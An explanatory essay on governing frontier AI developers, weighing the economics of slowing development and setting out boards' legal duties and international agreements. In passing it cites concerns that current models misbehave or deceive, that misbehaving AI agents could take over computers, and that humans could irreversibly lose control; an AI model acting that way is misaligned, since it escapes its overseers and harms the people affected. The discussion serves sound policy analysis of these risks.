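# Control and innovation in governing frontier AI developers: what company boards can decide and what needs international agreement

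## What frontier developers, boards and international agreements are

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Only a handful exist, nearly all American or Chinese. Their models write software, find security flaws and help with scientific research, but attackers can use the same abilities. Each developer must therefore repeatedly choose between holding a model back to reduce the danger and pressing on for its benefits and to stay ahead of rivals. Managers make most of these choices, but directors, shareholders, national governments and groups of governments can sometimes overrule them.

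Suppose a developer has finished training a model and could release it on Monday, but one safety test needs four more weeks. The test measures how much the model would help someone break into a power company's network. A rival's model of about the same strength is three weeks from release. Real releases are sometimes closer together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as released on November 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. A four-week delay would have moved Anthropic from first of the three to last.

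The developer can also release the model only to customers it has vetted, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Or it can keep the model off the market and use it in-house. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models internally for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and in that time staff can use a model to help write its successor. Restraint, meaning a decision or rule that delays, limits or forbids the training, internal use or release of a model, may therefore stop a model's release but not its internal use.

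Many effects of the choice are externalities, which in economics are harms or benefits that fall on people other than those who make a decision. If the untested model helps someone black out a city, households lose power and the developer pays for at most part of the damage. Waiting also has externalities, because a hospital that would have used the model to find security flaws in its own network goes without it for a month.

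Made-up figures show how waiting can be worthwhile for everyone together but not for the company. Suppose the four-week delay costs the company $1 billion and its customers another $1 billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw that the test would catch and that would otherwise do $500 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $50 billion. Waiting saves the company an expected $0.5 billion, which is less than the $1 billion the delay costs it, so it releases without waiting. For everyone together, waiting is better because it saves an expected $5 billion and costs $2 billion. If the chance of a flaw were only 0.1 percent, the expected saving for everyone would fall to $0.5 billion, and the delay would do more harm than good. Nobody knows the true figures, and much of the disagreement over speed is about what they are.

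### Three meanings of control

People who argue about these companies use the word "control" for three different things and often slide from one to another.

It can mean restraint on a developer: a regulator that blocks a release controls the company in this sense. It can mean voting control, the power to elect most of a company's directors, which belongs to whoever holds enough votes. And it can mean human control of an AI system, which people lose when a system acts outside the limits they set and they cannot stop or correct it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has this last sense in mind when he names "loss of control of AI systems" as one of four risks for which outside testers should have to check every large model. (The others are cyberattacks, biological weapons, and automated research that could speed up the rest.)

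Increasing one kind of control does not increase the others. A founder with voting control can pause a model in an afternoon and end the pause just as quickly. A government that gains the power to restrain developers also gains power over the technology itself, which is why Amodei wants checks on governments as well as on companies. Restraint does not directly make a system obey its operators, but its advocates hope it will give researchers time to learn how to do that.

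### The developers and their lead

The five most important frontier developers are American companies. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, Meta makes Muse, and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so the law requires their directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

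80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* distinguishes the Chinese technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance from start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is another start-up. Most of the Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, although Alibaba kept its newest, Qwen4-Max, closed. Publishing makes restraint harder, because a company cannot withdraw a model that others have already downloaded, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers.

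METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press figures from the update that recent models finish tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

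Those are mostly tasks with a checkable answer, and ordinary work is messier. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds the same shortfall in what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about their internal use of AI, and he thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, the source of the most striking evidence to the contrary. METR investigated how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's own research and estimated that capabilities there now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range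 as 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the process down, so outsiders cannot check that part. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

The leading American developers are close in capability. Epoch combines many test results into one score, its Capabilities Index. The top model on that index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A new top model can come from the same company as the one it replaces. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were level on the index in late November. Google is close behind. Its Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's second-best model in October, which Mantell and Stewart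 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the nearest Gemini had come to the frontier since February.

China is further behind. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk estimates the gap is two months longer, because Epoch dates models by public release and American companies wait longer before releasing theirs. The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts a gap of up to nine months, because Chinese companies are losing access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models, which they are widely believed to have learned from.

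*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, however, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. But a small difference in score can correspond to a lag of many months. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about 5 percent below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of the same month and level with o4-mini, which OpenAI had released seven and a half months earlier. Both descriptions of the gap are true, but the one in months is more useful for judging how long anyone can safely wait.

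An American company that pauses alone has weeks before a competitor passes it. If all the American companies paused together, they would have months, perhaps longer, depending on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress.

### What a board does

A company's board is a small group of directors who decide by vote. They appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. They approve the company's strategy and its largest investments, and they oversee risk by making sure that someone looks for dangers and reports them to the board. They do not run the company. Most directors of a large company have other work, and the full board may meet only every month or two.

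The chief executive and other managers run the company. They choose which models to train, who may use them inside the company and when to sell them. In the example of the unfinished test, managers would normally decide whether to ship on Monday, and the directors would learn of the missing result only if the company's own rules required it or a worried manager told them. Once the directors know, they can order a delay and replace the chief executive if he or she refuses to carry it out.

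Shareholders own the company. They ordinarily elect the directors and vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the company's founding document. They cannot ordinarily instruct the board to hold back a model, but they can replace the directors if they have the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and board chair, holds shares that carry most of the votes, so directors who overruled him could lose their seats. By contrast, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects some of the directors. Amodei argues that the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

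Whatever its make-up, a board has authority only over its own company. It can order its managers to wait four weeks, but it can't make a rival that is three weeks away wait too.

### Pledges, declarations, treaties and inspections

To cover a rival developer, a commitment must include more than one company, and more than one country if the rival is abroad. Such commitments take several forms, which differ in whom they bind and whether anyone checks compliance.

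The lightest form of agreement is a company pledge, which is not legally binding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks (policies that link levels of dangerous capability to safeguards) and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The White House Accord of September 2026, which six American companies signed, is also voluntary, but domestic. A company that lies about keeping a pledge may break rules against deceiving customers or investors, but it is free to announce that it will no longer keep it.

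Governments can also make political declarations, which create no legal duty. Ministers can therefore sign one in a day, and a government that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should work together to address the risk.

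A treaty legally binds only the states that ratify it, not companies. If states agreed by treaty to forbid some kind of training run, each would still have to pass or use a national law to stop developers on its own soil, and a state that had not joined could host those developers. States can usually withdraw from a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

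Some treaties add inspection as a form of verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, a party from the start, ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of it.

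The Soviet case shows that a promise can be binding but unchecked. A company that voluntarily admits outside safety reviewers is in the opposite position, since it is open to checking but legally free to send them home. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes Amodei's plan, which begins with such reviewers working inside the companies, then moves to common standards among developers in democracies and eventually to global agreements. Amodei also proposes an international coalition of democracies that would be looser than a treaty with inspectors. Its members would align their rules and share chips, with each nation "retaining full authority over its own affairs".

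Sources disagree about how much of this governance a slowdown needs. Homeland Security News Wire holds that any successful attempt will require significant cooperation between rival companies and between nations, because each fears losing ground to the others. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate alone and probably keep its lead, since Chinese developers progress partly by following American ones and would have less to follow. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that numbers will settle the dispute. She asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer.

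The dispute is about two separate abilities, making a decision and keeping to it. To make a decision well, a group needs authority and enough information. It must then be able to keep to that decision after a competitor releases a model, investors complain or another country continues development. The directors in the example can order the test finished, but they may not still be holding the model back in the fourth week, when the rival's is on sale. Moving every such decision up to governments would be slow and would give them a great deal of power over matters that a board might have settled in one meeting. So the question for each decision about a frontier model is what the lowest level is, from the boardroom to an agreement between states, that can both make it and keep to it.

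## What is gained and lost by slowing development

A delay can benefit society but not the company, as the four-week example showed, and a modest change in the figures can leave both worse off. Suppose a three-month delay in releasing a model would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point. The catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion, but it would cost the company no more than $1 trillion, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Each month of delay costs society $3 billion in late benefits, including $2 billion of the company's profit. The delay would therefore save society an expected $10 billion at a cost of $9 billion, but save the company at most $1 billion at a cost of $6 billion.

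For society, the delay is worth 0.1 percent of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, and costs $9 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. The company gains 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, from waiting and gives up $6 billion, so on financial grounds it should release at once. It would choose to wait only if it had to bear at least $6 trillion of the loss.

If delay instead cost society $4 billion a month, a three-month delay would cost $12 billion and still prevent only $10 billion of expected harm, so society would also be better off with the early release. The company's choice would then be right for society, but only by coincidence, because the company's own calculation has not changed.

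Raising one input by a third reversed the result, and real estimates differ by much more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites probabilities for the worst AI catastrophes from 5 percent to 75 percent. The calculation also treats every dollar as equally valuable, which is reasonable for a month's profit but not for a technology that might make everyone many times richer or kill them.

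### How much danger faster growth can justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model for that larger gamble. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, running advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and each year of running it carries a probability δ that everyone dies. The only decision is how many years to run it. People then stop and live on at whatever level of consumption they have reached. The best place to stop is the consumption level c* at which

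v(c*) = g/δ

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. One more year of AI adds g to consumption and puts v at risk with probability δ. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and each extra dollar adds less to their lives.

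With growth of 10 percent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, growth divided by risk (g/δ) is 10, so AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. AI should then run for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and AI should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so AI should not run at all, whatever γ is. Jones says that his two risk figures are "completely made up".

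His second model needs no yearly figure because AI brings a single gamble at the start. The model gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| How fast the value of income falls (γ) | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
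| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, however rich a person is, so in the lower two rows infinite consumption justifies barely more risk than 10 percent growth. The value of living longer has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people then weigh the years they could gain against the years they could lose. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on higher consumption.

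Giving more weight to the distant future strengthens whichever case is already stronger, the one for slowing AI development or the one for continuing it. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent if AI has no effect on lifespans, and raises it from 30 percent to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate.

The model in *The AI Dilemma* does not include safety research, and Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while such research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include that possibility, and in August 2025 reported that an error in the code had hidden cases in which a pause was the best choice.

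Society can also spend money on reducing the risk, with or without a delay. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that such values can justify spending as much as 5 percent of national output a year for two decades, if the spending works. At least 1 percent is justified in most of the cases Jones tried, even when he gave no weight to future generations. For comparison, he reckons that the United States gave up about 4 percent of output during the Covid-19 pandemic to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is stricter, concluding that a planner with realistic aversion to risk would nearly always avoid AI capable of transforming the economy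 unless it was almost completely safe.

### Waiting to learn

Jones assumes a planner who already knows the odds, whereas the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume one who does not but can learn by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology has become.

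In a simplified form that fits their numerical example, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − r) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − s)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is what the sector gains by switching today. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is what the sector loses from then on if it is stuck, which is the old output it can no longer produce plus the damage in excess of the new output. The damage is d times the new output, ρ is the discount rate, and r and s are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

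If η is zero, the right side is zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. Caution is justified only when the switch may be irreversible. By this reasoning, releasing a model for download calls for more caution than keeping it on the developer's own computers.

In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. They also assume that a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that damage would be between one and five times output. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, the switch to the new technology should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8 percent, the switch should take almost 60.

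The conclusion that a better technology should spread more slowly is odd, and it does not hold for every sector. Under the paper's figures, the least harmful sectors should switch sooner, after about nine years instead of 18. The most harmful sectors should wait longer because the possible damage grows as fast as the technology does. Where damage would be smaller than the output gained, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The size of the effect depends heavily on the 4 percent discount rate. At that rate, a permanent yearly loss that starts at $1 is worth about $71 today if it grows at 2.6 percent a year, but $500 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

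Waiting helps in this model because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk, from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years. But this learning depends only on time, not on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this for simplicity, and that an early trial in a few sectors may be worthwhile if people learn from use. AI developers do learn a good deal from use, so the model probably overstates how much they would learn by waiting alone.

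A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only the damage it would have to pay for itself, so it switches too early, as the company in the invented example did. A tax on use equal to the rest of the expected damage would correct this. Barring the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until there is more evidence would partly correct it. Both remedies apply to the use of AI in places such as hospitals and power companies, so they don't address dangers that arise inside a developer before it has sold anything.

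### What waiting costs

The strongest argument for speed is that people are dying of diseases that AI might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those figures, launching superintelligence immediately would increase average remaining life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 percent.

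Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula would be 33 percent. The calculation also compares only launching now with never launching. When Bostrom includes the option of launching later, with safety research reducing the risk in the meantime, waiting up to several years is often best.

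Bostrom counts only people now alive, and leaves for later work an analysis that includes future generations, who have everything to lose from extinction. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom expects older people to favour an earlier launch, other things being equal, because they have less time to wait. But Häggström, who is 58, sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of reaching 65.

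On Bostrom's assumptions, a long delay could lead to many deaths. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from developers and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and quickly end almost all deaths, the ten-year delay would lead to around 600 million more deaths.

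It is doubtful, though, that AI would get new drugs to patients quickly. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European approval process, and Amodei expects AI to overload that process unless governments reform it. He wants them to accept computer simulations in place of some slow experiments, for example. Where new drugs are waiting for approval, delaying AI by a few months does patients little harm, and faster approval could save more of them than faster AI development. A government could slow AI development and speed up drug approval at the same time.

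How much economic growth is lost depends on how much development stops. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual growth in the United States. At the low end of that range, in an economy of $30 trillion (roughly the size of America's), a one-month delay to all of this automation would leave output about $15 billion lower in each following year. A delay at a single company would cost far less, because most of its customers could use a rival's model in the meantime.

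The benefits for defence are harder to estimate. A model that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, so a delay hurts defenders if attackers already have something as good. But a developer can release such a model only to vetted customers, as OpenAI did with its security model, so that those defenders don't have to wait. On national defence, Amodei argues that declining to build AI could leave it to authoritarian governments, so the harm from a delay depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

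### What regulation has done to innovation elsewhere

No one has measured how a compulsory delay to frontier AI would affect innovation, but economists have studied the effects of other rules. In France, many labour regulations start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses administrative records to compare firms on either side of that threshold. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below it. Firms just below the threshold also increase their innovation less than others do when demand for their products rises. A firm with 49 employees has a reason not to develop a new product if success would mean hiring a fiftieth. Using a growth model fitted to these patterns, the paper estimates that the regulations reduce innovation across the French economy by 5 to 6 percent.

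A larger effect followed the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and the number of new ones fell by half. They estimated that, in the long run, it reduced the benefit users get from apps by about a third. They did not set a value on the privacy gained. Because the law affected almost the whole store at once, the estimate depends heavily on timing, and the effects of other changes in the same months are hard to rule out.

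Rules can also encourage particular kinds of innovation. The European carbon market makes large industrial plants pay for their emissions and exempts smaller ones. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared firms whose plants were covered with similar firms whose plants were not. The covered firms increased their low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent, and their other patenting did not fall.

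Very little of the French result applies to OpenAI or Google, which are far above any such threshold. It may apply to companies approaching $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the main duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws begin (Frazier, 2026, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). Frazier adds that start-ups dispute whether the exemption spares them. The GDPR is a better guide to broad AI rules that affect thousands of small firms, such as the hourly notices that some American legislators want chatbot companies to display. Frazier would leave ordinary AI products largely alone, limit intervention to proven risks at the frontier, and give laws an expiry date so that legislators have to check whether they worked.

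The carbon market is the most encouraging precedent for rules that reward safety work, but it relies on a tonne of carbon dioxide being easy to measure, and the danger of an AI model has no comparable unit. If a safety test is badly chosen, a company may get better at passing it without making its models safer.

Another possibility is to let developers proceed and make them pay for any harm afterwards. The economist Joshua Gans finds that such liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. It suits harms that a company can afford to pay for. In the invented example, though, the company would choose to wait only if it had to pay at least $6 trillion of the loss, and it has only $1 trillion.

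### What the extra time would be used for

When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody had a good answer for how to use the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or seriously deceive anyone. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he now believes that an extra year or two spent making models pursue the goals their developers intend would greatly reduce the risk.

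He also worries about the alternative. He fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over enough computers to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But he doesn't estimate how much risk a year of research would remove, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this.

Gan models a developer over the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control during that period is 75 percent. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start reduces this to 40 percent, which implies that each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Both probabilities are the AI Futures Project's judgments, but Gan assumes that the lower one would result from a pause.

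The value of the pause depends on how productive research is. If research is half as productive, the same arithmetic gives a 57 percent chance of catastrophe after the year's pause. If nobody learns anything, the chance rises slightly, to about 76 percent, because the existing models are a little dangerous and remain in use for another year.

The effect of a pause also depends on how the developer uses its chips. Gan assumes that a developer normally uses half its computing power to make models more capable and 5 percent for safety. If the freed half goes to serving customers and safety research gets no chips, knowledge grows at half its usual rate, since researchers still learn something from models in use. If the freed half goes to safety research, that research has 11 times its usual computing power, but knowledge grows at only a little over twice the usual rate because Gan assumes that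 extra chips bring diminishing returns.

Under the most protective plan Gan examines, the developer puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then resumes development on the original schedule, 12 months late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so keeping to that schedule takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if research is only 69 percent as productive as his main estimate. But customers get nothing for two and a half years, which no company would volunteer for. And if research is less than 57 percent as productive, no plan can both keep the danger below his monthly limit and finish within a year of the original date.

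Bostrom and Gan give reasons for pausing at opposite ends of this period. Bostrom would often hurry to build the first system able to match people across the board, then pause before deploying it widely. He expects researchers with the real system to examine to make very rapid progress for weeks or months, and fairly rapid progress for about a year after that. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A year's pause at the start adds a risk of less than 2 percent while it lasts, but a one-month pause just before the end carries a risk of more than 40 percent, because the models already running are so dangerous. A late pause is better only if having the real system speeds up research enough to outweigh that risk.

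Bostrom also considers a developer that tests its system as safety work proceeds, launching early if the results are good and continuing the work if they are bad. In his model, this does better than any pause whose length is fixed in advance, but only when the people in charge are willing and able to stop a launch after a bad result.

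## What the law asks of a company's directors

Directors who see a bad test result can stop a launch. Corporate law allows this even when the delay costs shareholders a lot of money, but rarely requires it.

The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. For most frontier developers that state is Delaware. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation there, and so is OpenAI's main company. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation, as was Meta when a Delaware court ruled on its directors' duties in 2024. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

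### The freedom to delay

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to gather the important information that is reasonably available and give it proper attention before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves or anyone else.

Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and do not usually ask whether the board's decision was right. A shareholder who objects to a delay normally has to show a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence. Gross negligence is hard to show. Cook (2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, described it as "akin to recklessness" in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management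 L.P*.

In the classic example, from 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent. They had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the agreement. The next year the state's legislature allowed companies to add a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies now have one.

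So directors who study the test plan, ask what the missing result might show and vote to wait four weeks have little to fear, even if a rival takes half their customers in the meantime. The main limit is that directors of an ordinary corporation may look after other people only as a way of increasing the company's long-run value to its shareholders. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence that Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, had adopted as directors against eBay, a minority shareholder. They said it protected the classified-advertising site's culture of community service, but could not show that it served shareholders.

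Directors of an AI developer can nearly always justify caution as protecting the company's long-term value, because an accident with a model would bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and lost customers. A well-advised board records this reasoning in its minutes.

### The duty of oversight

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks and its compliance with the law. The duty began with a lawsuit over Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in fines and repayments over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for not noticing the misconduct. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. He added that only a sustained or systematic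 failure to do so would make directors liable, and he thought this was possibly the hardest claim in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that a plaintiff must show either that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the directors must have known that they were neglecting their duty. AmSouth's board had received regular compliance reports, so the suit failed. But the court classed the duty as part of the duty of loyalty, so charter clauses that protect directors from liability for carelessness do not cover a breach of it.

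Plaintiffs kept losing nearly all of these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream had killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and nearly ran out of money. A shareholder used his legal right to inspect the company's records. They showed that the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no rule requiring managers to tell the board about contamination, although managers had been getting alarming test results for years. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food-safety regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It held that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and that directors must make their own effort to monitor it.

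The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss it regularly. They also alleged that after the first crash the directors accepted managers' assurances and treated the matter mainly as a threat to Boeing's reputation. In 2021 the Court of Chancery ruled that these allegations were enough for the case to proceed on both grounds in *Stone*, failing to set up a monitoring system and ignoring warnings. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

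Neither the Blue Bell nor the Boeing case reached trial, so the courts decided only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach. Even getting that far is difficult, because the claim belongs to the company and its board ordinarily decides whether to sue. A shareholder can take over the claim only by giving specific reasons to think that at least half the directors could not judge it impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves.

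A frontier developer's board that received no reports on dangerous capabilities would look much like Blue Bell's. But it could protect itself fairly easily by setting up a safety committee, hearing from it regularly and following up on warnings. The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to find out about the unfinished test, but much less reason to wait for the result.

### Lawful decisions that endanger other people

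Delaware allows corporations to pursue only lawful business. Directors who knowingly let a company break the law act in bad faith, even if doing so is profitable. If a state AI statute required the four-week test, a board that knowingly skipped it would be in serious legal trouble.

In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had missed warning signs in the market for risky mortgages. It held that the duty of oversight does not make directors liable for misjudging the risk of a lawful business decision.

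The SolarWinds case, which concerned software, is closer to AI. In 2020 hackers slipped malicious code into an update from the company, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Shareholders alleged that the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for two years. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was central to the business, but it dismissed the suit in 2022 because the directors had assigned the subject to committees and the shareholders had not shown that they knowingly let the company break the law or otherwise acted in bad faith.

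In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a Meta shareholder tried to make directors responsible for harm to outsiders in general. He argued that because most of Meta's investors also own shares in hundreds of other companies, its directors should not pursue profits that damage the wider economy. His complaint drew on press reports of Meta's internal research, including a finding that heavier use of Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls.

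Laster dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. He agreed that a business can profit by pushing costs onto others, and said the law can deal with this through regulation and taxes. Founders who want directors to serve wider interests can also write that into the charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts that boards have no obligation to reduce such harms but argues that they may choose to.

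In the invented four-week example, an ordinary board must therefore take seriously the $50 billion of damage that the company would pay for. It can lawfully disregard the other $450 billion, except where that damage would in turn harm the company.

### Public benefit corporations

Since 2013, Delaware has let companies organize as public benefit corporations. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines one as a for-profit company whose charter names at least one public benefit. Section 365 requires its directors to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

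Anthropic's purpose under its charter is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. The statute doesn't say how much weight directors must give to each of the interests they balance. A board that put safety first in almost every decision and a board that considered it for a few minutes before a release could both claim to have balanced those interests.

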